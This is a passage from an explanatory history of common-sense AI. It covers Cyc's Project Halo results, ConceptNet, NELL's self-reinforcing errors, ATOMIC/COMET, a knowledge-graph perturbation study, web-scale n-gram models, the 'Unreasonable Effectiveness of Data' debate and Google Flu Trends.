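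The professors also found Cyc's explanations the hardest to follow. Cyc could describe any step of its reasoning in English without a prepared template, but it included far too many steps, and some explanations ran to more than 16 pages. The professors rarely found mistakes in them, but complained that trivial reasoning made the chemistry hard to find.

### Why a hundred times more knowledge made no difference

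Vulcan had designed the free-form questions to go slightly beyond the syllabus. One asked why tap water conducts electricity well when pure water does not. Some questions needed a little common sense, and the organisers wanted to see whether SRI's and Cycorp's extra general knowledge would help. They were surprised that Cycorp did not do better. Across the whole exam, they found no measurable advantage from Cyc's additional knowledge.

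Cycorp's approach to multiple choice accounts for some of its low score. Its system first tried to prove one of the five options. If that failed, it tried to rule out the wrong ones, and it sometimes gave more than one letter, which earned no credit. The other teams specified in advance which method to use for each question. Cycorp may have done relatively well on the detailed answers because its multiple-choice strategy could not hurt it there. But that strategy doesn't explain the free-form results, because those questions had no options.

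SRI's four chemists are another likely reason for its lead, and the other two teams said afterwards that they would use chemists if they did it again. But Ontoprise, which like Cycorp had no chemists, also started without general knowledge and still finished slightly ahead of Cycorp. If broad general knowledge had been a large advantage in this exam, Cycorp should have beaten Ontoprise comfortably.

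How the teams prepared also mattered. Vulcan had given them 50 sample questions. SRI worked backwards from these to the knowledge it needed. Cycorp started with the textbook to avoid fitting its knowledge too closely to the samples, then had to rework much of that knowledge once it turned to the questions. Ontoprise ran into the same problem. After its engineers had encoded the 70 pages of textbook, their system could still handle only about 30% of the sample questions, and they had to refine it to reach about 70%.

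The best defence of Cyc is that this was the wrong test for it. A self-contained chemistry syllabus leaves little room for knowledge about human motives or everyday objects, and the test had only 38 free-form parts. OpenHalo also contained only part of Cyc. The organisers suggested that Cycorp's engineers may have been unable to apply Cyc's knowledge to this challenge. That is plausible, but it is a problem for the breadth hypothesis. If specialists first have to connect general knowledge to each new subject, it won't be available when something unexpected happens.

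A few questions defeated all three systems. One concerned phenol, a very weak acid, in a very dilute solution. The usual shortcut for the concentration of hydrogen ions takes the square root of the acid's equilibrium constant times its concentration:

√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, which gives a pH of about 7.4

An acid dissolved in pure water should have a pH below 7, so the result makes no sense. The shortcut fails because it ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water. The question was whether the answer was acceptable and, if not, what might have gone wrong. To answer it, Cyc had to check its own result and whether its method was sound, and the larger knowledge base did not give it that ability.

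Another question was about the difference between the subscript 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. All three systems had the knowledge needed to work out the difference, but none had a method for doing it, so more facts about chemistry would not have fixed this.

Each team's hand-coding in the pilot cost roughly $10,000 per textbook page. At that rate, encoding a 1,000-page textbook would cost about $10 million. The organisers said the cost had to fall a great deal before the approach could be viable.

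### Outsiders with the released versions

Cycorp also licensed a larger version, called ResearchCyc, to researchers. In a 2010 study of its usability, Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran found that newcomers had trouble understanding how it was organised and locating the knowledge they needed. This makes outside testing difficult, because when a newcomer gets a poor answer, the relevant fact may be missing or may be in a context the newcomer never found.

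Ramachandran, Reagan and Goolsbey, some of them Cycorp staff, had tried a different approach in 2005. They translated around 90% of ResearchCyc into first-order logic and ran several general-purpose theorem provers on it, which search for a chain of steps from given statements to a conclusion. In principle, the translation lets people use Cyc's knowledge without Cyc's own reasoning modules. But experiments like these mostly test whether a prover can find the few relevant statements among an enormous number, so a prover can pass even if the statements are false or useless.

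Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University, has had more success as an outside user. For years his group has built its own reasoning systems on knowledge taken from Cyc, so Cyc's contents can be useful outside Cycorp, at least to specialists willing to invest the time.

### Verdicts on forty years of work

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both want AI systems to have common sense, reviewed the field in 2015. They noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of the contents, abilities and limitations of Cyc, which was by then three decades old.

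Yuxi Liu was harsher in a 2025 essay based on archival research, calling Cyc a failure. Liu estimates that it grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is four times the money and about ten times the labour that Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated in 1987. Their size estimate is hard to compare with Liu's because they counted frames, which can each hold several assertions. Cyc never came to learn mostly by reading in the way they had promised.

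Cycorp supported itself for decades on government contracts and commercial work, including a system that helped researchers at the Cleveland Clinic turn their questions into searches of patient records. Liu argues that the known commercial applications used ordinary methods for building expert systems, combining databases and retrieving information, which larger companies also sold. He found no evidence that Cyc's common-sense knowledge gave the company an advantage. That is a fair reading of the public record, but companies rarely publish comparisons of the software they buy, so an advantage could have gone unreported.

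Forbus and Marcus both defended the project after Lenat died in 2023. Forbus credited Cyc with showing that formal statements and reasoning could scale up to a significant part of common sense. He pointed out that large companies' knowledge graphs, which store entities and the relations between them, contain many more facts than Cyc but can express much less. Marcus admired Lenat for taking on a problem that most of the field had avoided. These are good reasons to study Cyc. The military engineering test also gives some support to Forbus's point about expressiveness, since one general rule covered several quite different machines. Neither defence includes a measurement of how Cyc behaves at the edge of its coverage.

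No published evaluation has run the founders' two 1985 tests of brittleness on Cyc at close to its full size. Without such results, outsiders can't estimate what share of everyday situations Cyc's 30 million assertions cover, or whether Cyc fails less often than a smaller system in the situations they don't cover. Testing has also become harder because Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017.

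## Common sense from volunteers and from web pages: ConceptNet and NELL

By the late 1990s, Cyc's staff had been writing assertions by hand for about fifteen years, and the web had opened up cheaper ways to collect the same kind of knowledge. Ordinary people already have common sense, and thousands of them could type some of it into a website. Open Mind Common Sense, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 1999, collected sentences this way, and they became a resource called ConceptNet. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, used web pages instead of volunteers. It started running at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010 and was meant to keep extracting facts from the web 24 hours a day, with no end date.

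### Sentences from volunteers

Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, describes how the Open Mind website collected common sense from volunteers. The team considered using Cyc's formal language, but couldn't expect the public to learn it, so volunteers wrote in plain English. Some of the 25 or so activities gave them a sentence to complete, such as "A hammer is for ___". Others were more open-ended. For example, after reading "Bob had a cold. Bob went to the doctor", volunteers added that Bob wanted to feel better, that people with colds sneeze, and that the doctor might have worn a white coat. By 2002, about 8,000 people had contributed 400,000 pieces of knowledge, a third of which fitted none of the 90 or so patterns used to sort them.

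At first Singh tried to reason in English directly, with rules that matched the grammar of one sentence and produced another. When a user typed "My cat is sick", his program combined this with statements that a cat is a kind of pet, that people care about their pets and that a veterinarian helps sick animals. It then searched the web for "call a veterinarian". The method avoids translating English into logic, but its rules are loose. One of his sample rules goes from "Bob drove" to "Bob owns the car", which is wrong when Bob drives a taxi or a hire car.

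### From a sentence to a relation

ConceptNet is a knowledge graph in which labelled relations join short English phrases. Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, explain how software turned the volunteers' sentences into relations:

1. About fifty patterns pick out the phrases and the relation between them. "A lime is a sour fruit" gives *IsA(lime, fruit)* and *PropertyOf(lime, sour)*.
2. The software corrects spelling, drops words such as "the", and reduces the rest to a basic form, so that "apples" becomes "apple".
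3. It merges duplicates, keeps a count of how often people stated each one, and links variants such as "bike" and "bicycle".
4. It generalises. If apples, bananas and peaches are all fruits and all sweet, it adds *PropertyOf(fruit, sweet)*.

Step 4 causes a problem with the lime, because a program that passed the properties of fruit back down to each kind of fruit would conclude that limes are sweet as well as sour. Cyc could weigh the two conclusions against each other, but ConceptNet has little more than the counts for choosing between them.

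The relations are also less precise than Cyc's. ConceptNet records that the effect of "fall off bicycle" is "get hurt", but not who gets hurt. A Cyc rule contains variables, so it can specify that the person who falls is the person who gets hurt. ConceptNet also keeps all the meanings of a word in one node, so facts about "lead" the metal are stored with facts about leading.

Liu and Singh accepted this because they wanted something that worked on ordinary text. To use Cyc on an email, a program first has to resolve every ambiguity in it, which is very hard. With ConceptNet, the program can look up the phrases as they are written. Students at MIT built working applications with ConceptNet in a single term.

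In 2004 ConceptNet had 1.6 million assertions, drawn from 700,000 sentences written by 14,000 people. Cycorp's published figure for Cyc at about the same time was also 1.6 million, but the match means little because 1.25 million of ConceptNet's assertions were generic links between things that go together, such as bad breath and mint. Only about 400,000 named a specific relation.

### How good the volunteers' knowledge was

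Human judges rated a sample of the original Open Mind sentences. They found 75% largely true and thought 84% were things a person would know by high school. Of the assertions that volunteers had stated outright, 85% came up only once, so no second person had confirmed most of the statements in ConceptNet.

Liu and Singh also asked five people to look up 100 concepts each in an earlier version, 90 of which they chose themselves. The judges found few errors and rated its comprehensiveness 3.4 out of 5 on average, with wide variation from one concept to the next. Of the concepts they tried, 11.3% were missing. The true gap was probably larger because, as Liu and Singh pointed out, people asked to think of a common-sense concept come up with the most obvious ones, which volunteers are likely to have covered already.

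The Media Lab coped with patchy coverage by choosing applications in which a mistake did little harm. *Beating Common Sense*, a survey of the lab's projects, calls such applications "fail-soft". One of them watched a user write an email and suggested photographs to go with it. If ConceptNet's predecessor had nothing on weddings, the user got a poor suggestion and ignored it. Choosing such applications limits the harm from each failure but doesn't lower *b*, the failure rate beyond coverage. This approach wouldn't have worked for MYCIN, because a mistake in its medical advice could seriously harm a patient.

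### Version 5.5

By version 5.5, ConceptNet had grown to over 21 million relations between 8 million terms in many languages, using a core set of 36 kinds of relation. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) lists sources including the Open Mind sentences, online games that collect everyday facts, and part of OpenCyc. But 18.1 million of the relations came from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, so the growth was mostly in vocabulary and translation, and much less in facts like "a car is used for driving".

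Speer and colleagues did not measure what share of the 21 million relations were true. They tested whether ConceptNet improved word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector) so that words people use in similar ways get similar vectors. Their method adjusts existing vectors to make this sum as small as possible:

Ψ = Σᵢ [ αᵢ‖qᵢ − q̂ᵢ‖² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² ]

Here q̂ᵢ is the original vector for word *i* and qᵢ is the new one. The first term keeps each word close to its original vector. The second pulls it towards every word *j* that ConceptNet links to it, and α and β set the strength of each pull. The method uses only the existence and weight of each link and ignores the relation labels.

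The adjusted vectors matched human judgements of how closely words are related better than any rival set did, including on a test of rare words, for which text alone provides little evidence. On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, they scored 56.1%, compared with 48.6% for the best embeddings without ConceptNet and 57.0% for the average applicant.

Results were much weaker on the Story Cloze Test, which requires common sense about events. It gives four sentences of a story and two possible endings, only one of which makes sense. People get nearly all of these right, and guessing gets 50%. The ConceptNet vectors got 59.4%, while a set made from text alone got 59.9%. Speer and colleagues concluded that any good word vectors would reach about 59%, because a sensible ending tends to be on the same topic as the rest of the story. Their method only averaged the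 vectors of the words, so it could not use ConceptNet's knowledge of causes and effects.

### How NELL extracted facts

NELL needed far less human labour. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Never-Ending Learning*, describe a system that began with a list of categories, such as sport and city, and relations, such as which athlete plays which sport. For each one it had about a dozen examples. It also had 500 million web pages, later 1.2 billion, and permission to run 100,000 Google searches a day. It then repeated the following cycle:

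1. It starts from known examples. For cities, these might include Pittsburgh and Toronto.
2. It finds the wording that tends to surround them, such as "mayor of ___", and looks for other phrases in the same position.
3. Other extractors search for different evidence. One looks at spelling, such as names ending in "burgh". Another looks for web lists that contain several known cities, and a third uses images.
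4. Constraints link the results. A beverage is a kind of food and can't also be a city. The relation between a zoo and its city needs an actual zoo and an actual city.
5. A program called the knowledge integrator combines the proposals and sets a confidence for each. NELL's developers call the results beliefs. A belief counts as high-confidence if one extractor gives it at least 0.9 or if several propose it independently.
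6. All the extractors retrain on the updated knowledge base, and the cycle begins again.

The constraints let NELL learn a lot from few examples. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of knowledge bases, illustrates this with Elvis. Evidence that he was a singer makes it more likely that he released a certain album, and vice versa. NELL had over 4,100 learning tasks and more than a million constraints linking them.

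### What NELL got right

After its first 67 days, NELL's knowledge base contained 242,000 beliefs, of which an estimated 74% were correct. By July 2017 it contained 117 million, but only 3.81 million of those, or about 3%, were high-confidence.

To see whether NELL was improving, Mitchell and colleagues took twelve versions saved at different times up to November 2016 and had each one produce its 1,000 most confident new beliefs for 31 categories and relations. People checked about 11,000 of them. Each version was scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct beliefs are nearer the top of the list. The scores rose over the years, so NELL got better at extracting facts, but none exceeded 0.6.

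Accuracy varied widely between categories. Of the top 1,000 beliefs in each category, well over 95% were right for rivers and body parts, but fewer than half were right for machine-learning authors and capital cities. Part of the problem with capitals must be that there are only about 200 countries, too few to fill a list of 1,000 with true answers. NELL also ran out of planets, and went on to propose "counter earth" and "asteroid ida". It spent a year looking for new countries without finding a useful one, and nothing in the system detected this. Like the expert systems that McCarthy criticised, NELL had no way of detecting the limits of its knowledge.

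New facts also got harder to find. NELL depended on repetition, so it found common items first. For emotions, it began with "gladness" and "loneliness", and years later it was adding "cavilingness" and some phrases that weren't emotions.

### How one wrong belief breeds others

Because the extractors retrain on NELL's own output, an error that gets into the knowledge base becomes a training example. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, told the *New York Times* in 2010 that NELL had classed "Internet cookies" as a baked good. It had also read about deleting Internet cookies, so when it read about deleting files, it classed files as baked goods too. More mistakes followed, until Mitchell removed the original error by hand.

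A later case involved positions in sports teams. NELL correctly classified "quarterback" and "first base" as positions, but it also came to include phrases ending in "layer", perhaps because "player" ends in the same letters. Mitchell and colleagues noted that NELL had no easy way to distinguish "defence layer", which might be a position, from "cloud layer", which is not.

The constraints catch many errors, but only those that conflict with something else. If NELL had a category for computer files and a rule that files are not food, it could have rejected the baked files. But if related beliefs are all wrong in the same way, they support one another. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that a system like this can check whether its beliefs are consistent, but never directly whether they are correct.

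They did find a partial way round this. Suppose several extractors each judge whether a phrase names a city, and they make their mistakes independently. If two of them have accuracies p₁ and p₂, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Three extractors form three pairs, and anyone can measure how often each pair agrees without knowing the right answers. Those three agreement rates are enough to calculate each extractor's accuracy, provided the extractors make independent mistakes and each does better than chance. The mistakes of NELL's extractors weren't fully independent, but a version of the method with a weaker assumption came within 0.01 of the true accuracies, on average, for 15 categories. A system could use such estimates to warn people which categories to distrust, though NELL could not yet do this when Mitchell and colleagues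 wrote. Each estimate also covers a whole category, so it wouldn't identify a single entry such as "cloud layer".

People did much of the correcting instead, marking about 85,000 beliefs as wrong over NELL's first 802 cycles. That is a small number compared with 117 million beliefs, but NELL was still far from learning by itself.

### What nobody writes down

Web pages also mostly leave common sense out. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme drew attention to this problem as reporting bias, the difference between how often things happen or are true and how often people write about them. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) gives examples of facts that people seldom write down, such as that rain is wet and that cars have wheels.

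Reporting bias is especially damaging for a system like NELL, which treats repetition as evidence. More web pages give it more facts about things people choose to mention, such as teams, companies and cities. Hardly anyone writes that cars don't catch diseases, so more pages add much less evidence for that fact, which would have stopped a program from diagnosing measles in a Chevrolet.

Researchers looked for sources in which people are more explicit about common sense. Texts for children are one, because children are still learning what adults find obvious. Further training on these texts improved language models' ability to produce common-sense statements. *Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums* (2019) used questions that people type into search engines and forums, because a question such as "Why are bananas yellow?" implies that bananas are yellow.

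Open Mind avoided much of the problem by asking people directly. This may be the best argument for using volunteers rather than web pages, although volunteers could only enter facts they thought of.

The bias also affects people who depend on other people's words. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals matched the poor information in what sighted people say. But *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) cites several studies in which models trained only on text still learned a good deal about how things look and feel.

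### Models that write the missing statements

In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released ATOMIC, a graph of more than 870,000 if-then statements about everyday events. Paid crowd workers were given an event, such as one person complimenting another, and wrote why the first person might have done it, how the second would feel, and what each might do next. A typical entry is that the second person will probably return the compliment.

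COMET, from the same group and the same year, is a language model trained first on a large body of text and then on entries from the ATOMIC or ConceptNet graph. Given an event and a type of relation, it learned to produce the rest of the entry, and it could then do the same for events that were not in the graph. Human judges accepted about 77% of its best ATOMIC-style statements and 92% of its ConceptNet-style ones.

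A search for a phrase missing from ConceptNet returns nothing, so the gap is obvious. COMET produces a fluent answer for almost any event. It is more useful because most of those answers are reasonable, but a wrong answer looks the same as a right one. MYCIN's advice on cholera had the same problem.

Two years later, a language model replaced the crowd workers too. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), researchers prompted GPT-3, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI, to write ATOMIC-style statements, and a separately trained "critic" model filtered out the poor ones. The resulting graph beat the human-written one on quantity, quality and diversity. A model a hundredth the size of GPT-3, trained on the filtered statements, produced better common-sense statements than GPT-3.

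Evidently GPT-3 had picked up much of what crowd workers knew, despite reporting bias. The critic was also needed to separate GPT-3's good statements from its bad ones. The original plan had been to put knowledge into programs that lacked it, but by this point the graph had become a way of getting knowledge out of a language model.

### Whether the stored statements helped

An accurate knowledge graph can still be of little use to a program. The most direct test is to add the graph to a question-answering system and see whether the system's score rises, then damage the graph and see whether the score falls.

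Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, did this with ConceptNet. They trained two systems with the real ConceptNet, each combining the language model BERT with a component that processes the part of the graph related to each question. They then froze the systems and replaced the graph with damaged versions. One version had its relation labels shuffled, so that a child might be "used for" a classroom. Another connected phrases to the wrong partners, and another kept only ten links. For the last version, a program learned by trial and reward to replace labels with implausible ones while keeping the system's accuracy as high as possible.

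The two multiple-choice tests were CommonsenseQA, whose questions come from ConceptNet, and OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science. The table shows each system's percentage of correct answers.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Real ConceptNet | 56.9 / 57.2 | 66.8 / 68.0 |
| Labels shuffled | 53.4 / 53.4 | 67.0 / 67.3 |
| Phrases connected wrongly | 53.4 / 52.2 | 66.6 / 67.0 |
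| All but ten links deleted | 52.2 / 51.0 | 66.8 / 67.6 |
| Labels replaced by the trained program | 55.2 / 55.5 | 67.3 / 67.7 |

ConceptNet raised scores by three to six points. On OpenBookQA, nearly all of that gain remained after every kind of damage to the graph, including the deletion of almost the whole graph. So the gain did not come from looking up facts in ConceptNet when the systems answered questions. Perhaps training with the graph had improved them in some other way. When Raman and colleagues blanked out the graph component's output, the systems kept more than half of the gain.

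On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, simple damage to the graph wiped out the gain, so the graph's content did matter. Only the trained program could make the statements implausible and still keep about half of the improvement. The results probably differ because CommonsenseQA's questions came from ConceptNet, which was therefore bound to contain the relevant links. OpenBookQA is closer to real use because its questions were written without reference to the graph, and there the facts made almost no difference.

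Raman and colleagues also showed three people the chains of links that the systems had weighted most heavily when they answered correctly. Even with the real ConceptNet, the raters gave the chains an average score of only about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for usefulness to the question. The raters often disagreed, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the systems probably were not reasoning from the facts the way a person would.

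These were small models by later standards, and the study doesn't rule out a better design that uses ConceptNet's facts properly. But it means that a higher score after adding a graph is poor evidence that the system uses the graph's knowledge.

### What became of the projects

Open Mind Common Sense wound down in 2016. NELL's developers published its growth only up to July 2017, and it never became the general source of everyday knowledge they had hoped for. ConceptNet lasted longer, largely as material for other research. It supplied the questions for CommonsenseQA, and *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) used it for lists of related concepts, preferring a graph to a language model because a graph's answers are reproducible. The lists still needed cleaning to remove duplicates and long phrases.

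As of 2026, developers who want a program with common sense start with a large pretrained language model. Some connect it to a knowledge graph for particular facts, but they no longer expect the graph to supply common sense.

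## Web-scale data in place of written rules

ConceptNet and NELL gathered knowledge with less effort than Cyc, but they still stored it as separate statements. During the 2000s, many researchers working on language stopped writing statements and instead counted words in huge amounts of text, using the counts to tell what people normally write. Lenat had thought a program needed hand-written common sense before it could learn much from text, but these researchers expected simple programs to do well without it if they had enough text.

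### A billion words to choose between "then" and "than"

An influential early experiment came from work on a grammar checker at Microsoft. Banko and Brill considered designing a better learning method, but first tried training existing methods on far more text (*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, 2001). The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than", given a sentence with the word hidden. Any well-edited text provides training examples without hand labeling, because its writer has already chosen the right word.

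Earlier work on this task had used less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion from news articles, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They tested on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training text. A companion paper, Banko and Brill, in *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, describes their simplest program, which works as follows:

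1. It looks at the words just before and after the gap, and picks the candidate that appeared most often between those two words in training.
2. If it has never seen that pair, it uses only the word before.
3. If that fails, it uses only the word after.
4. If that fails too, it picks the candidate that is most common overall.

Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold, up to a billion words. The worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. The simple program was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, so years of comparisons on small texts may have favoured the wrong methods.

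A thousand times more text raised accuracy in choosing between "then" and "than" from 96.2% to 98.8%, which removed two-thirds of the errors. For "among" and "between", accuracy rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, which removed nearly half.

Banko and Brill then examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after a billion words. In 57% of these errors, the sentence contained a helpful word that was missing from the training text, so more text might have fixed them. Another 42% were cases like "It's like you're king of the hill", where the nearby words fit both "you're" and "your". More text would not fix these, because the program used too little of the sentence.

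Few tasks come with data that is already labelled. Banko and Brill estimated that paying people to check the part of speech of every word in a billion-word text would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. As a cheaper alternative, they trained ten versions of a program on a million labelled words, had them label more text, and kept the examples on which all ten agreed. Accuracy on "then" and "than" reached 97.2% after 100 million words of automatically labelled text, but fell to 95.9% after 500 million, slightly below where it had started. When they accepted every label from a single program, accuracy on "among" and "between" fell to 53%, little better than guessing. NELL's errors spread in a similar way, because it also trained on its own output.

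### Predicting a word by counting

A sequence of *n* consecutive words is called an n-gram. An n-gram model estimates how likely a word is from the few words just before it. Suppose a text of a million words contains "the red" 500 times, and "wheelbarrow" comes next 5 times. Then:

P(wheelbarrow | the red) = 5 / 500 = 0.01

The model scores a sentence by multiplying these probabilities together, one for each word. It contains no information about what a wheelbarrow is.

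If a phrase such as "rusty red wheelbarrow" never appears in the text, its count is zero, and any sentence containing it gets a probability of zero, even though the phrase is good English. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10¹⁵ three-word sequences, a thousand times as many as a trillion-word text could hold. Most are nonsense, but the missing ones that make sense still cause this problem.

Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a patent application from Google, describe a way to handle missing phrases by dropping the first word and looking up what remains, with a penalty. They had published a very simple version in 2007 under the name "stupid backoff", usually with a penalty factor of 0.4. If the text contains "red" 1,000 times and "red wheelbarrow" 10 times, the score is:

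S(wheelbarrow | rusty red) = 0.4 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.004

If "red wheelbarrow" were missing too, the model would apply the penalty again and use the frequency of "wheelbarrow" alone. If "wheelbarrow" occurred 20 times in the million words, the result would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 20 / 1,000,000, or 0.0000032.

The method is "stupid" because the scores for all the possible next words don't add up to 1, as true probabilities must. More careful methods correct for this, but doing so takes a lot of computation on a very large text. Google's team ran stupid backoff on up to two trillion words and found that its quality approached that of the careful methods as the text grew.

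Backing off is a crude version of what Lenat and Feigenbaum's engineer does when specific knowledge runs out. It gives the model a reasonable score for a new phrase, so the model does a little better beyond its coverage. But the model can only use words within its window. A five-word model predicting the verb after "The keys to the old wooden cabinet" uses only "the old wooden cabinet", and will probably score "is" above "are" however much text it has counted.

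Yuret (2006), in *using google as language model*, took counts of word sequences from Google's search engine, which Yuret estimated to cover about ten trillion English words. Going from three-word to four-word sequences helped about as much as going from two to three, but five-word sequences added little. Yuret also had difficulty finding test passages that Google had not already indexed, and testing a system on passages it has already counted can't show how it handles new ones.

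### More text, better translations

Machine translation made heavy use of these counts. To translate a French sentence *f*, a statistical system looks for the English sentence *e* that makes this product largest:

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

The first factor measures how natural the English is, and an n-gram model can estimate it from English text alone. The second measures how well the two sentences match. Estimating it requires documents that exist in both languages, such as United Nations proceedings, and this parallel text is much scarcer than English text.

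*On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) gives results for English-to-Spanish translation systems trained on different amounts of parallel text. The systems include phrase-based ones, which rely on counted phrases, and a neural network. Scores are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a system's wording matches human translations.

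| Parallel text (English words) | Phrase-based | Phrase-based, plus a language model from 2 billion words | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| About 12 million | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 386 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

The phrase-based system gained about 1.2 points on average each time the training data doubled. Extra text in the target language added 5.4 points when parallel text was scarce but only 1.8 when it was plentiful. The neural system was almost useless with little data but performed best with a lot, so the claim that simple methods win with enough data did not hold here.

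In Google's 2007 tests, translation quality kept improving as the language models grew, up to the largest size the team tried. In 2014, very large n-gram models built from web pages for each target language still improved translations into several languages by 0.5 to 1.4 BLEU points. The English model was trained on 975 billion words.

Added text improved translation less when it came from a different kind of source than the documents being translated, because word counts can differ between sources. Google's voice-search model had a million-word vocabulary that lacked only 0.57% of the words in new queries, but its performance still depended strongly on whether the queries came from the United States, Britain or Australia. Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that most of the word-frequency estimates they examined stabilized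 as the text grew, but those for some words had not stabilized after a billion words. They concluded that researchers had to improve their statistical models as well as collect more text.

### The case against writing things down

In 2009, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira turned this experience into a general argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They compared the Brown Corpus, a carefully labelled collection of a million English words, with a trillion-word collection that Google had released in 2006. The newer text was unlabelled and full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but they thought its size more than made up for this because it captured even very rare things that people do.

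Halevy and colleagues asked why speech recognition and translation had succeeded before apparently easier tasks, such as labelling parts of speech. People translate documents and transcribe speech every day for their own reasons, so many finished examples already exist. Nobody labels parts of speech in daily life, so someone has to pay experts to do it, and they work slowly and often disagree. Halevy and colleagues therefore advised researchers to choose methods that could use the data already available.

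Their second piece of advice was to memorise. Translation systems of the time consisted mostly of huge tables of phrases with their translations, and used general rules only where these did better, as with dates and numbers. They also advised keeping rare cases. Discarding them to get a tidier model was almost always a mistake, because much web data consists of events that are individually rare but common as a group.

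An image-editing program by James Hays and Alexei Efros shows how memorising could work. To remove a car from a photograph, the program filled the hole with a piece of another photograph. It did badly with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well with millions. Halevy and colleagues suggested that many tasks have a threshold like this. There are infinitely many possible sentences, but people care about only a limited number of distinctions, so a billion or so examples may cover nearly everything that matters. If this strong claim were true, a system would meet cases outside its coverage so rarely that its failure rate on them would hardly matter.

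Halevy and colleagues were doubtful about the Semantic Web, a plan to publish information in agreed formal vocabularies so that programs could exchange it. They argued that experts had already written the easy vocabularies, for things like dates and locations, and that covering the many rarely used concepts would cost too much. They cited Project Halo's cost of $10,000 per page for chemistry, which would come to $10 quadrillion for the trillion pages then on the web. Competing groups also wanted different vocabularies, and some publishers would lie.

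Even with formal labels, a program would still have to do much of the interpretation. A column labelled "Company Name" may contain "HP", which could mean Hewlett-Packard or Helmerich & Payne, an oil-drilling firm. The program can often tell which from the rest of the column, since other entries that are stock-market abbreviations suggest the drilling firm. Tables already on the web could also help it identify synonyms among column headings. Two headings may mean the same thing if they rarely appear together but appear alongside the same other headings.

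Halevy and colleagues objected to having people write statements by hand, but not to using logic to combine them. They praised a system that answered a question about vegetables by combining two statements from web pages, "kale is high in calcium" and "calcium helps prevent osteoporosis".

### Objections from 2009

The essay drew quick replies. Stefano Mazzocchi, a software developer, complained that it set statistics against structure, although Google had grown by using links, a machine-readable structure that people add to web pages by hand. Peter Norvig answered in the comments on *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a post about the dispute on the blog The Noisy Channel. He was happy to use structure that hundreds of millions of people were already producing, even if it was messy, but he doubted that a few researchers could produce a perfect version.

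Another commenter objected that the method in the photograph example would work only at famous sights. The commenter reasoned from Zipf's law, under which frequency falls roughly as a power of rank, that a few places have millions of photographs and millions of places have almost none. Norvig replied, correctly, that the program didn't need pictures of the same street because it could borrow from other streets, so it didn't depend on having seen every case.

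The commenter's stronger example was music. Oscar Celma found that about half of a system's recommendations went to roughly 100 of some 10,000 artists, and almost none went to the long tail, the many artists who each have few listeners. Norvig thought users could reach the tail by asking more specific questions. But he accepted that search engines should help people who don't know what to ask, and that nobody could yet match an idea in one science to the same idea in another science that used different words for it.

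A more practical complaint from scientists outside Google was that they did not have Google's data. Hull (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Google*, noted that programs reading the biomedical literature could mostly get only the abstracts, because publishers charged for the full articles. Hull thought hand-labelling models of metabolism was worth the high cost. He also wanted the word "often" added to the claim that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less, and the neural translation results suggest that he was right.

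O'Reilly's *Untapped opportunities in AI* raises a related problem for robots. A self-driving car can rely on detailed maps of ordinary roads, but a Mars rover may have to cross ground that nobody has measured.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but usually about two weeks late. Google's engineers took 50 million common search terms and checked how closely each one's popularity had followed the CDC's past figures. They picked 45 of the best matches and fitted a simple formula to convert those terms' combined share of all searches into a share of doctor visits. They did not have to explain why anyone searched for a term. On data they had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with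 the CDC's figures, where 1 is a perfect match.

There were billions of searches, covering 50 million terms, but only 1,152 CDC figures to match them against. If one unrelated term in a million followed the figures by accident, there would be 50 such terms, more than the model used. The engineers did find and remove searches about high-school basketball, which is played during flu season, but removing odd terms by hand was not enough. Flu Trends completely missed swine flu when it arrived in 2009, outside the usual season, which suggests that the model had partly been detecting winter rather than flu.

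Google revised the model that year. In the 2011–12 season, the new version overestimated flu by more than 50%, and in early 2013 it was predicting more than twice the CDC's figure. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Projecting forward from three-week-old CDC figures gave better results.

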